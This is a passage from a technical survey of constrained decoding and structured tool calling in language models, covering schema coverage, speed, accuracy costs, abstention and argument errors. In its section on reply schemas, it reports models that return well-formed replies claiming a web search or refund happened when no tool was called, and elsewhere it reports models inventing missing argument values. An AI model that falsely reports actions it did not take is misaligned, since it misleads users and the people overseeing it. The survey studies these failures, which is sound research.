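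Some of the exceptions from 2024 remain. Both companies still list refusals and truncated output. OpenAI's exception for parallel calls now applies only to fine-tuned models. If one of these models makes several calls in one turn, OpenAI turns strict mode off. Anthropic describes another exception, in which the model may return an `enum` value with different capitalisation, such as "Conversation Topic 3" when the schema permits "Conversation topic 3". This produces no error message. Anthropic tells developers in its guide to strict tools that they don't need to validate calls, but this exception is reason enough to keep validating them, or at least to ignore capitalisation when comparing values.

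Availability can also depend on where a developer gets the model. AWS offers `strict: true` for tools in Amazon Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. But for Claude, Anthropic lists the feature only on the older Bedrock integration, with Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

Strict mode applies only once the model starts a call. OpenAI's help pages guarantee that when the model emits a function call, the arguments fit the schema. If the support agent promises a refund in prose but doesn't make a call, strict mode has no effect. A developer can set OpenAI's `tool_choice` option to `required`, which forces at least one call, but then the model can't abstain when no tool fits.

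### How much of JSON Schema the engines cover

An engine's guarantee depends on how accurately it translates the schema. To test these translations, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas in ten sets. The schemas include function signatures, Kubernetes configuration files, the *Washington Post*'s content formats and thousands of schemas from GitHub, which the researchers sorted by size. They tested four open-source engines and the OpenAI and Google Gemini APIs on eight of the sets, leaving out the easiest and hardest GitHub schemas.

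JSONSchemaBench distinguishes three kinds of coverage. A schema has declared coverage if the engine accepts it without an error, and empirical coverage if the output in the experiment satisfies it. True coverage requires the engine to permit every valid output and block every invalid one. Testing cannot establish true coverage, because most schemas permit infinitely many outputs. The compliance rate is the ratio of empirical to declared coverage, and it estimates how reliably an engine enforces the schemas it accepts.

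The open-source engines ran with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and a limit of 40 seconds each for compilation and generation. These are the results, in percent of schemas, for function calls and for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
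| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 86 | under 1 | not reported |

On function calls, even this small model was right nine times in ten without constrained decoding, and the open-source engines added three to six percentage points. On the hard schemas, the best engine tripled the success rate but still failed on more than half. Outlines failed mainly because it timed out.

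OpenAI's API accepted only 9% of the hard schemas but produced valid output for all of those. XGrammar accepted 69% and produced valid output for 41% of those. Developers find out at once when OpenAI rejects a schema, but they get no warning when an engine accepts a schema and enforces only part of it. The APIs ran their own, larger models, so their figures for valid output aren't directly comparable with the others.

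Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, a set of hand-written cases in 45 categories, to look for the same problem. An engine is under-constrained if it permits invalid output. XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and was under-constrained in 1.

These measurements date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since, but silent gaps remain. *DConstrain* (October 2026) reports that for 124 of the benchmark's schemas, XGrammar accepted a complete JSON text that broke the original schema. One of the benchmark's schemas uses the keyword `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one option, and lists both "integer" and "number" as options. The number 5 matches both, so it breaks the schema, but a grammar that permits any of the options would accept it.

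*GRID* (2026) presents another engine and reports these errors separately. The engine rejected 79 of 315 sampled schemas with an explicit error, including those with if/then conditions. For the schemas it compiled, it never blocked a valid output, but in 68 cases it allowed an invalid one because it is designed to ignore certain limits on values.

### Speed

Checking the whole vocabulary after every token could slow generation considerably. Geng and colleagues measured the slowdown on function-call schemas, running one request at a time on Llama-3.1-8B. Without a constraint, the model took a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token. Constraining it with llama.cpp or Outlines raised the median to about 30 milliseconds, and Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

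Guidance cut the time to 6.4 milliseconds, making constrained output faster than unconstrained output. It does this by skipping the model when the grammar allows only one continuation. Once a refund call has started, for example, Guidance can add `"order_id":` automatically, and the model has to generate only the order number.

Newer engines have reduced this overhead. *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports compiling most of the benchmark's schemas within one millisecond, partly because it uses a different parsing method, the Earley parser. GRID took a median of 28 microseconds to produce a mask, a tiny fraction of the time a model usually needs to generate a token.

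The overhead is moderate on busy servers, which handle many requests together. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that a JSON constraint on vLLM 0.23, with batches of 8 and 32 requests, slowed Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 1.05 to 1.07 and Qwen3-8B by a factor of 1.19 to 1.27. In the worst case, output fell from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second. The author, Verma, had predicted that throughput would fall by at least half.

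The delay on first use can matter more for agents that change tools often. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Editing a tool's description doesn't affect the stored grammar, but changing a schema's structure means compiling the grammar again.

### From valid calls to correct calls

A call has to be valid to be correct, so

P(correct) = P(valid) × P(correct | valid)

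where the last term is the share of valid calls that are also correct. Constrained decoding raises P(valid) to one, or close to it. If it leaves the calls that were already valid unchanged, accuracy can't rise by more than the share of calls that were malformed. With greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely token, a mask has no effect at all on a call that already fits the grammar.

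*Inference for Reasoning Models* tests this on BFCL v4. Verma compared each model's own output with schema-constrained output on simple Python function calls, using 40 items for each of five random seeds. A structural match with the reference answer counted as correct.

| Model | Valid without constraint | Valid with constraint | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
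| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Llama and Mistral had no malformed calls to repair, but almost half of their calls were still wrong. Qwen's validity rose by 15.5 points and its accuracy by 5.5, so only about a third of the repaired calls were correct, assuming that enforcing the schema didn't change the other calls. About 62% of Qwen's calls that were valid from the start were correct. Malformed calls therefore seem to have had the wrong content more often than well-formed ones, perhaps because both kinds of error are more common on difficult requests.

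The test is small, and Verma didn't record the exact version of the scoring package. Verma also had to leave out a fourth model family because the scorer couldn't read its call format. The result still agrees with the formula. MiniMax-M3 produced one malformed call in 93, so repairing the format could add at most about one point.

Constrained decoding helps more when a model's format is less reliable. Dang and Ermon applied it to diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Masking invalid tokens at each position separately doesn't work for these models. If the output must be a two-character number, both "1." and ".1" are valid, but a model that fills the two positions independently may produce "..". Dang and Ermon's method instead samples whole sequences according to their probabilities, restricted to those that a finite automaton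 accepts.

On live BFCL tasks, this raised the accuracy of Dream-7B, a diffusion model, from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding. With random sampling, it raised accuracy from 22.3% to 69.0%. The method added less than 5% to the running time. The much larger gain under sampling suggests that randomness had mostly caused errors in the form of the calls, which a grammar can prevent.

*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) shows that a grammar helps little when most errors are in the choice of function or arguments. Qi tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 BFCL requests, each with two to four candidate functions. When the model answered without reasoning first, 3% of its outputs contained no readable JSON and another 3% named a function that didn't exist. It chose the wrong function from the list in 30.5% of cases and gave wrong arguments in 19.5%. A perfect schema constraint would have addressed 6% of the outputs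 and left 50% wrong.

When the model could reason for up to 32 tokens before the call, wrong choices of function fell from 30.5% to 1.5%. Qi also tested a constraint on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 63.5% when forced to pick a function name from the list after 32 tokens of reasoning. With no constraint, a prompt that had the model name the function and its main arguments before writing the JSON scored 83.0%.

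A grammar also doesn't ensure that the values inside a call are correct. *STAGE* (2026) studies a related task, turning source text into JSON, and compares using a grammar with extra training on that task. For Qwen3-4B, the grammar improved the structure of the output but not the accuracy of its values, while training raised value accuracy by 22 points.

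## What constrained decoding can cost

Constrained decoding guarantees the form of a call, but several studies have found that models give worse answers when they have to follow a format. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether this loss comes from the token mask used in decoding or from the request for a format. The answer matters for tool calls because a model that loses accuracy under a schema will make calls that are valid but wrong.

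### Asking for a format and enforcing it

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models the same questions under increasingly strict format rules. The models answered in free text, in JSON, XML or YAML as the prompt requested, or in JSON mode. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the rules became stricter. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

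Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, the responses had one field for the reason and another for the answer. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer first. Because a model generates text in order, it produced the answer before any reasoning. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's Structured Outputs, which keeps the fields in the schema's order. On the same task, the model scored 86.07% with Structured Outputs, 83.11% in free text and 76.00% in JSON mode. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it still scored higher in free text than with Structured Outputs, 94.57% to 91.71%.

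Field order also matters for tool arguments. Anthropic's strict mode writes required arguments first, so if a shop wants its agent to calculate a refund before writing the amount, the tool's schema must include a required argument for the calculation, listed before `amount`.

The 2024 results already suggested that the prompt could lower scores without a mask. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.70% on GSM8K when the prompt asked only for JSON, and 49.25% when it also specified a schema. Almost all of the model's JSON was readable, so parsing errors don't explain the drop.

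In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and logic under three conditions: free text, a prompt that asked for a format, and the same prompt with constrained decoding. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by about 1.6 more. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it even without constrained decoding.

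The mask raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from format, so they tried to recover an answer from malformed output before marking it wrong. A harness usually can't do that with a malformed tool call, so the mask would help an agent in a way that these accuracy scores don't measure.

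The request seems to do harm by cutting the model's reasoning short. Of the structured answers, 71% were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions, and the median difference across all answers was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most, with or without a mask. Two remedies recovered most of the loss on the reasoning tasks:

- In two-turn generation, the model answers freely and then converts its answer to the required format in a second call. This significantly improved 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened 2.
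- With thinking turned on, the model reasons in a separate scratchpad before it writes the structured answer. This improved 43 comparisons but worsened 11.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no performance when prompted to use a format. However, GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points under an enforced XML grammar, with no similar drop under JSON.

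An average of 1.6 points is a poor guide to a single model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* repeats the comparison on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds, and there the request did little harm while the mask sometimes did a lot:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

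Requesting JSON helped two of the three models. Enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points, gpt-oss's by 4.4 (a noisier measurement) and Llama's by 25.3. Qwen3-8B did much worse in Lee and colleagues' study, losing 9.1 points on competition mathematics when asked for JSON and 15.6 when the decoder enforced it. The loss depends on the task and the prompt as well as the model, so developers have to measure it on their own systems.

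Setup mistakes can also distort these measurements. In Verma's first run, Qwen scored only 27.2% in free text because its thinking mode was on and long reasoning hit the token limit before the answer. This produced an apparent format effect of about 27 points.

### The constraint tax in small models

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, looked at models with fewer than three billion parameters, which developers choose for phones and other local devices. The tax is the accuracy a model loses when a constraint replaces a looser interface on the same problems:

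Tax = max(0, Acc(baseline) − Acc(constrained))

The formula counts a gain as zero, and Ray reports gains separately.

In the main test, three models answered 1,000 synthetic problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. Compared with a prompt that asked for JSON, enforcing a schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

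These figures overstate the loss to a working system, because the 19.7% includes correct answers inside JSON that failed the schema. Counting only outputs that software could use, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. Both Qwen models got worse under the schema, while SmolLM2-1.7B got better because it had written so much malformed JSON without one.

Ray's calendar test is closer to ordinary tool use, and the loss in accuracy is much larger. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calls that create a calendar event, with a title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All its calls were valid with or without schema enforcement, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with only a prompt to 48.0% with the schema enforced. In 102 of the 104 failures with enforcement, only the duration was wrong. For example, when a user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model produced a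 call that a calendar would accept but that booked 180 minutes.

This result is puzzling because the calls were already valid, and a mask leaves valid calls unchanged under greedy decoding. If Ray's model decoded greedily, something besides the removal of invalid calls must have differed. For example, the prompt may have been different, or the grammar may have required a field order or spacing that the validator didn't. The test therefore shows that one complete set-up failed, but not that masking caused the failure.

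Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint late. In the calendar test, ordinary code converted the calls from the prompt-only run into the required object, which kept accuracy at 91.5%.

### When a mask cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions a mask can't make the correct answer less likely. Their proof starts from the masking formula, in which each permitted token's probability is divided by Z_t, the total probability of all permitted tokens at that step. Multiplying over all the tokens of the correct answer, Y*, gives

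P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / ∏Z_t ≥ P(Y*)

Here P(Y*) is the probability that the model samples the correct answer without a mask, and P_C(Y*) is the probability with one. The product ∏ runs over all steps, with each Z_t measured along the path of the correct answer. Each Z_t is at most 1, so the product is too, and dividing by it can't lower the probability.

Suppose the support agent has looked up the order and is about to write the refund call. Without a mask, it writes the correct call with probability 0.36. On the way to that call, it could break the format in two places. It assigns 10% probability to prose at the first token and 20% to a quotation mark at the amount. The mask removes both options, so Z_t is 0.9 at the first of these steps, 0.8 at the second and 1 everywhere else. Their product is 0.72, so the probability of the correct call rises to 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.50.

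The proof needs these assumptions:

- **The constraint permits the correct answer.** If the mask blocks any token of Y*, its probability falls to zero.
- **Some permitted token always has a positive probability.** Otherwise Z_t is zero and the model has nothing to sample.
- **The prompt is the same with and without the mask.**
- **The reasoning before the answer is the same.** The proof takes a fixed piece of reasoning and constrains only what follows it.
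- **Both conditions expect the same format.** An answer that is right in substance but that software can't extract counts as wrong in both.

The probability rises only if the mask also removes at least one token that the model might have chosen instead on the path to the correct answer. If it removes none, the probability stays the same.

Most of the earlier losses fall outside these conditions. The 3.9 points that Lee and colleagues attribute to the request come from a change of prompt. The 1.6 points they attribute to enforcement are also consistent with the proof, because their formats had a reasoning field and the mask was active while the model filled it in. Nguyen and colleagues show that constraining the reasoning can help or hurt, depending on which lines of reasoning the constraint removes. GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to answer first is an extreme case, because no reasoning came before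 the answer. Llama's loss of 25.3 points must also involve a broken assumption, but the published scores aren't enough to identify which one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish format constraints, which fix only the structure, from validity constraints, which also use knowledge about the answer. For the last-letter task with four words, a validity constraint requires exactly four letters. When they kept the prompt and expected format the same, combining both constraints consistently beat unconstrained decoding. Validity constraints gave the more reliable gains, up to 17.4%. The list of three currencies in the refund schema acts as a validity constraint, because it rules out wrong values as well as malformed ones.

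Constraining the reasoning had less predictable effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a competition set by 6.6%.

The experiments used simple JSON formats and no tool calls. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their averages to function calling, where a schema controls more than presentation. A constraint can determine whether an agent acts at all, and two studies have measured this effect.

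### A reply schema that blocks tool calls

Some agents must follow a schema for their final reply as well as for each tool call. The shop's website, for example, might need a JSON object with a customer message and an order status. Many APIs let a developer specify this schema with a `response_format` setting and supply tools in the same request.

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the two features can conflict. Their company's agent analysed trade enquiries, and it stopped searching for information when they turned on a reply schema. They then tested six open-weight models, with 20 to 397 billion parameters, and the closed model GPT-5.4-mini. Every model had the same task, which required a web search and a query to a knowledge base, in three conditions:

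| Condition | Open-weight models | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, no reply schema | Called a tool in 100% of runs | Called a tool in 100% of runs |
| Tools and reply schema | Called a tool in 0% of runs | Called a tool in 100% of runs |
| Reply schema, no tools | Valid JSON in 80–100% of runs | Valid JSON in 100% of runs |

The open-weight models could use tools and could follow the schema, but they didn't use tools while the schema was active. To find the reason, Li and colleagues traced a request through the source code of SGLang, one of the two serving engines they used:

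1. The server reads the reply schema from `response_format`, and XGrammar compiles it into a grammar.
2. At the start of the turn, the grammar permits only JSON that fits the reply schema.
3. Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket. The grammar forbids that token, so the model can't begin a call.

JSON permits an angle bracket inside a string, although Li and colleagues state that it never does. The conclusion still holds, because text inside a string of the final reply wouldn't open a tool call.

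The mask acts after the model has computed its probabilities and sets the probability of starting a tool call to zero, however likely training has made one. This explains why other fixes failed. Setting `tool_choice` to `required` didn't restore a single call, and neither did stronger instructions, a schema with only one to three fields, or fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples.

The first assumption of the no-harm proof does not hold here. The correct next step is a tool call, which the constraint forbids, so P_C(Y*) is zero.

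The failure is easy to miss because the reply is well-formed. Some models returned empty fields. One filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and other outputs set `need_search` to true although no search followed. The support agent could likewise return valid JSON telling the customer that it had refunded the kettle when it had called neither tool.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to run the model in two passes. In the first, the tools are available and the reply schema is off, so the model can make as many calls as it needs. In the second, the tools are off and the schema is on, and the model writes its final reply from the results the harness collected. In the company's agent, this raised the share of runs with a tool call from 0% to 100%, with 5 to 8 calls per session, and all the replies still fitted the schema. The second pass adds a model call, in which the model has to read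 the request and the tool results again. An engine could avoid the extra pass with a grammar that permits either a tool call or the final reply, which Li and colleagues suggest as future work.

The main comparison was small, with one task and five runs per condition, but more than 200 further queries to one Qwen model also produced no calls. The trace makes the result convincing for Qwen's call format, because a masked token can't appear in any run. It doesn't directly show why the GPT-OSS and Nemotron models stopped calling tools. The result also doesn't apply to every server, since GPT-5.4-mini shows that an API can offer both features together, though outsiders can't see how OpenAI does it.

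### Tool names, "None" and abstention

A constraint can also affect abstention even when the model can still abstain. Many agents use a router, a model that picks one tool from a list or picks none. A developer can restrict the router's output to the tool names plus "None", so that every output is valid and the model can still decline to pick a tool.

Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether small models still abstain under this constraint. The test used 200 user requests from the MetaTool benchmark, each in two versions. In one version, the ten tools on offer included a suitable one. In the other, they didn't, and the correct answer was "None". Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered in English and Korean under three conditions:

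- In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- In the short condition, it wrote without a grammar, but the server stopped it at the end of the first line.
- In the constrained condition, it also had one line, and the grammar permitted only the ten tool names and "None".

The prompt was identical each time. A simple comparison of free and constrained output would combine two effects, because a grammar limits both what the model can write and how long it can go on. The short condition separates them. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

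| Model and language | Abstention: stopping early | Abstention: adding the grammar | Abstention: total | Tool selection: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

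Correct abstentions fell most for the smallest model in English, from 65.0% to 35.5%. The total loss was statistically clear in four of the six rows, and no row had a clear total gain, although tool selection improved in all six. On average, the constrained models gained 30.1 points where a tool was needed and lost 14.7 where none was. The paper on PA-Tool, a method that adapts tool definitions to small models, had reported a similar trade-off in English.

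For the smallest model in Korean, the total of −0.5 combines two large, opposing effects. Stopping the model after one line lowered its score by 20.0 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. Lee found that, across all six rows, the grammar turned 698 responses that were wrong in the short condition into correct abstentions, and 545 of those had contained no readable answer. Lee describes the grammar's effect as repair because it mostly made unreadable output readable.

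Much of the 4B model's gain in tool selection also came from the format. When it could write freely, it often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong. Stopping its output after one line alone raised its English score by 53.7 points, out of a total gain of 59.6.

The losses don't contradict the no-harm proof, because its assumption of a common format fails here. In the free and short conditions, Lee's scoring accepted a sentence as an abstention if it contained "None" before any tool name. The prompt doesn't change and the grammar permits "None", but it forbids such sentences.

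A made-up example shows how this can reduce accuracy. Suppose no tool fits, and the model can begin in one of three ways:

| Beginning | Without grammar | With grammar |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no suitable tool, so None." | 0.5 | 0 |
| An unsuitable tool's name | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "None" | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The grammar doubles the probability of the bare answer "None", which matches the proof. But without the grammar, the sentence also counted as a correct abstention, so the grammar lowers the total probability of a correct abstention from 0.7 to 0.4. Under greedy decoding, which Lee's test used, the model switches from the sentence to the unsuitable tool. The comparison with the free condition also violates the assumption of fixed reasoning, because the constrained model cannot generate an explanation before answering.

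Lee's measurements partly support this explanation. At the first token, the grammar removed a median of 37% to 77% of the probability, depending on the model and language. For the 1.7B and 4B models, the grammar was more likely to break an abstention when it removed more probability, but the 0.6B model showed no clear relation. Lee had also predicted that the grammar would break more abstentions in Korean than in English, but the results didn't support this.

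The test used raw text prompts instead of the chat format these models expect. In the chat format, all three models produced far fewer unreadable answers and the two larger ones abstained more accurately, so the losses may differ in size in a deployed router. Both this finding and the blocked tool calls concern open-weight models, and the abstention test included none above 4 billion parameters. A developer who restricts a small router to a list of names can check for the problem by testing it on requests that no tool fits, because a test with only requests that need a tool would show only the gain.

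## Missing, invented and wrong arguments

A call can name the right tool in the right format and still carry incomplete or wrong arguments. In the refund example, this can happen in four ways:

| Error | Example | Does the schema check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted required argument | The call has no `currency` | Yes |
| Omitted optional argument that the task needs | The shop needs a reason for every refund of damaged goods, but the call has no `reason` | No |
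| Invented value | The customer gave no order number, and the model writes `"A1001"` | No |
| Value copied or converted wrongly | The model copies the order total, 84.40, instead of the kettle's price, 49.90 | No |

A schema check examines only the call, so it can't tell whether the customer gave the number in `"order_id": "A1042"` or the model invented it. It can detect a missing `currency` because the schema requires that field in every call. But `reason` is optional in the schema, and whether this refund needs one depends only on the request and the shop's policy.

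### How a required field can lead to an invented value

Suppose the customer gives no order number. The agent should ask for it. If the model starts a refund call anyway and leaves out `order_id`, a validator stops the call. With constrained decoding, the model can't leave out `order_id`, so it has to make up a value. The schema accepts any string there, so the validator can't detect the error.

The risk increases when every argument is required, as in OpenAI's strict mode. The model then has to fill in `reason` even if the customer gave none. Permitting null lets the model leave the field empty. The shop could also permit null for `order_id` and have its own code ask the customer for the number whenever the model writes null.

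Models also invent values even when no grammar forces them to. Anthropic warns developers that its small Haiku models may infer missing parameters. It recommends its larger Opus model for ambiguous requests because Opus asks for clarification when needed.

### Removing a value from the request

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, tested what models do when information is missing. To classify the errors, they first ran ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for tool use, on requests from an existing benchmark. Annotators read the trajectories and labelled the argument errors without a fixed list of categories, comparing new labels with old ones until no new patterns appeared. Three annotators then refined the categories until their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, exceeded 0.9. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect.) They ended up with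 five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Corresponding error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The call lacks an argument that the task needs | Omitted argument, required or optional |
| Redundant information | The call sets an argument the user didn't mention, such as a limit on the number of results | Invented value |
| Hallucination name | The tool has no argument of that name | Schema violation |
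| Task deviation | A value doesn't fit the request, such as a wrong region, date or ID | Invented or wrongly copied value |
| Specification mismatch | A value breaks the documented type, range or format | Wrongly converted value |

For example, a user asked about Australia, and the tool required a region abbreviation. Writing "Australia" was a specification mismatch, and writing "US" was a task deviation. A schema listing the permitted abbreviations could catch "Australia" but would accept "US".

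Xiong and colleagues then collected 600 reference trajectories for each of four models and altered the inputs in 15 ways, which gave 9,000 test cases per model. Six of the changes were to the tool documentation, such as removing descriptions or stating the wrong data type. Four were to the user's request, and five were to the results that tools returned, such as renaming fields or corrupting the JSON.

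Removing a value from the request did the most damage. The table gives the share of cases with a task deviation. The first column of figures is a rough baseline, because the change it measures only rewrote field names in tool results in a different style.

| Model | Field names restyled | Wrong data type in documentation | First value removed from request | Last value removed from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
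| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.0% | 46.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.2% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 0.7% | 37.8% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 6.8% | 14.2% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

After a removal, the models could have left the argument out, but information was missing in only 3–10% of cases. They made up a value much more often. Only 4–11% of the faulty values closely matched the wording of the original.

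Sometimes the removal did no harm. When a request for "Japanese language (ja)" lost the "ja", the model could still work out the code. In other cases, the model called another tool to look up the missing value.

Stating the wrong data type caused specification mismatches in 20.5–24.0% of cases, compared with at most 7.3% for any other change. Removing the descriptions of required arguments raised the rate of missing information to 22.2% for ToolLLaMA and 15.3% for GPT-4o-mini, but had less effect on the other two models. Invented argument names stayed below 4% under every change, so Xiong and colleagues attribute them to the models themselves.

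These models date from 2022 to 2024, and the test used single-turn requests, with no user to answer a question. The results therefore show how models fill in missing information when they make a call without asking, but not how often a current agent would do that.

### Required arguments in AgentEscapeBench

Newer models differ widely in how often they omit required arguments. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Each puzzle is a network of tools and items, where one tool's output may be another's input. The tools run real functions, such as decrypting text or finding the shortest path through a graph, but in combinations the model hasn't seen before. An agent can inspect a tool to see its parameters, and the server reports any missing from a call.

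The table gives the average number of calls missing a required argument per puzzle, for puzzles with 5 to 20 tools and items. The last two columns are for puzzles with 20 tools and items.

| Model | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | All tool calls | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 151.2 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 120.4 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 213.6 | 53.3% |
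| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 150.6 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 101.2 | 71.0% |

On the 20-part puzzles, about 9% of calls from GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 lacked a required argument, compared with 0.3–0.5% for the other three models. GPT-5.4 made about a tenth as many of these errors per puzzle as GPT-5. Small differences in these averages mean little because each model attempted each puzzle only once and a stuck agent can repeat the same mistake, but the gap between the two groups of models is too large for these factors to explain.

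Models that supply every required argument can still supply the wrong values. Guo and colleagues also checked whether calls that depended on earlier results took their argument values from the outputs of the right tools. On the 20-part puzzles, 52.6% of these calls from Gemini 3.1 Pro did, as did 48.0% from Claude Opus 4.6. For weaker models, the share was below 20%. In the other calls, the model had guessed a value or taken it from the wrong tool. Sometimes it had to guess because it made the call before the necessary output existed.

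### What Agent Seer judged

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) reports fully correct arguments in only 42% of 391 records, but these records were generated as test material and don't show how a working agent performs. Apple's Agent Seer system uses the definitions on an MCP server to generate user requests, the tool calls that should answer them, and made-up tool results. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, wrote all of this for seven servers without running any tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from the same family, judged the calls.

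The judge gave the arguments full credit in 42% of records, partial credit in 57% and no credit in 1%. It gave full credit for the choice of tools in 77%. Inaccurate values were the most common argument fault, and the model seldom got argument names wrong. To check for bias between related models, Karumuri and colleagues had Qwen3.5, from Alibaba, judge the records again. Both judges found inaccurate values four to five times as often as the next most common fault. No human checked the scores, so the ranking of faults is more reliable than the 42% figure.

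The calls for Redis, a database, include clear cases of an omitted optional argument. The Redis `set` command stores a value and can take an expiry time. When a request implied temporary storage, the model often wrote the correct command, key and value but left out the expiry time. Such a call would run without an error, but the data would stay in the database indefinitely.

Across 222 tools on seven servers, those with more parameters tended to have lower scores, though the correlation was modest (*r* = −0.29). The server for Git, a version-control system, had the lowest tool-calling score. Its tools had 11.2 parameters on average, 95% of them optional. Seven of its tools have a parameter named `ref`, but its meaning varies. In one tool it sets where a list of changes starts, and in another it selects the version to compare against.

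### Values in the wrong language

A model may also copy a value correctly but fail to convert it into the language the tool expects. Suppose a customer asks in Chinese to send a parcel to Berlin. The model may write the city as 柏林, although the delivery service's database has only "Berlin". If the schema defines `city` only as a string, the call passes schema validation.

In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) translated BFCL requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the tools in English. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Errors rose substantially in all three languages, mainly because models wrote argument values in the user's language. In most of these cases, the model had chosen the right tool and the value had the right meaning.

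In another version of the test, the researchers translated each request but left the argument values in English. This greatly reduced the errors, and in some settings GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B did at least as well as with fully English requests. These models had mostly understood the foreign-language requests, and their errors came from how they wrote the values. In Igbo, which has much less training data, models copied fewer foreign words but misunderstood more requests.

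Luo and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the prompt and translating before or after the call. These measures reduced the errors considerably, but none fully matched the English results. The grader required an exact match, so it also counted as errors values that some real services would accept, such as 柏林, which a map service may recognise.

Translating every value would cause other errors. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) instead keeps values from the user in the user's language unless the API requires another. In the refund call, the currency has to be `EUR`, but the shop may want `reason` in the customer's own words. An `enum` can restrict the currency to accepted codes, and the description of `reason` should state which language to use.

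Translating tool definitions can also make agents less reliable. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, translated some of the tool definitions and left the rest in English. The average success rate on a single attempt fell from 0.68 with English definitions to 0.55 with definitions in five languages. Most of the drop came with the first added language.

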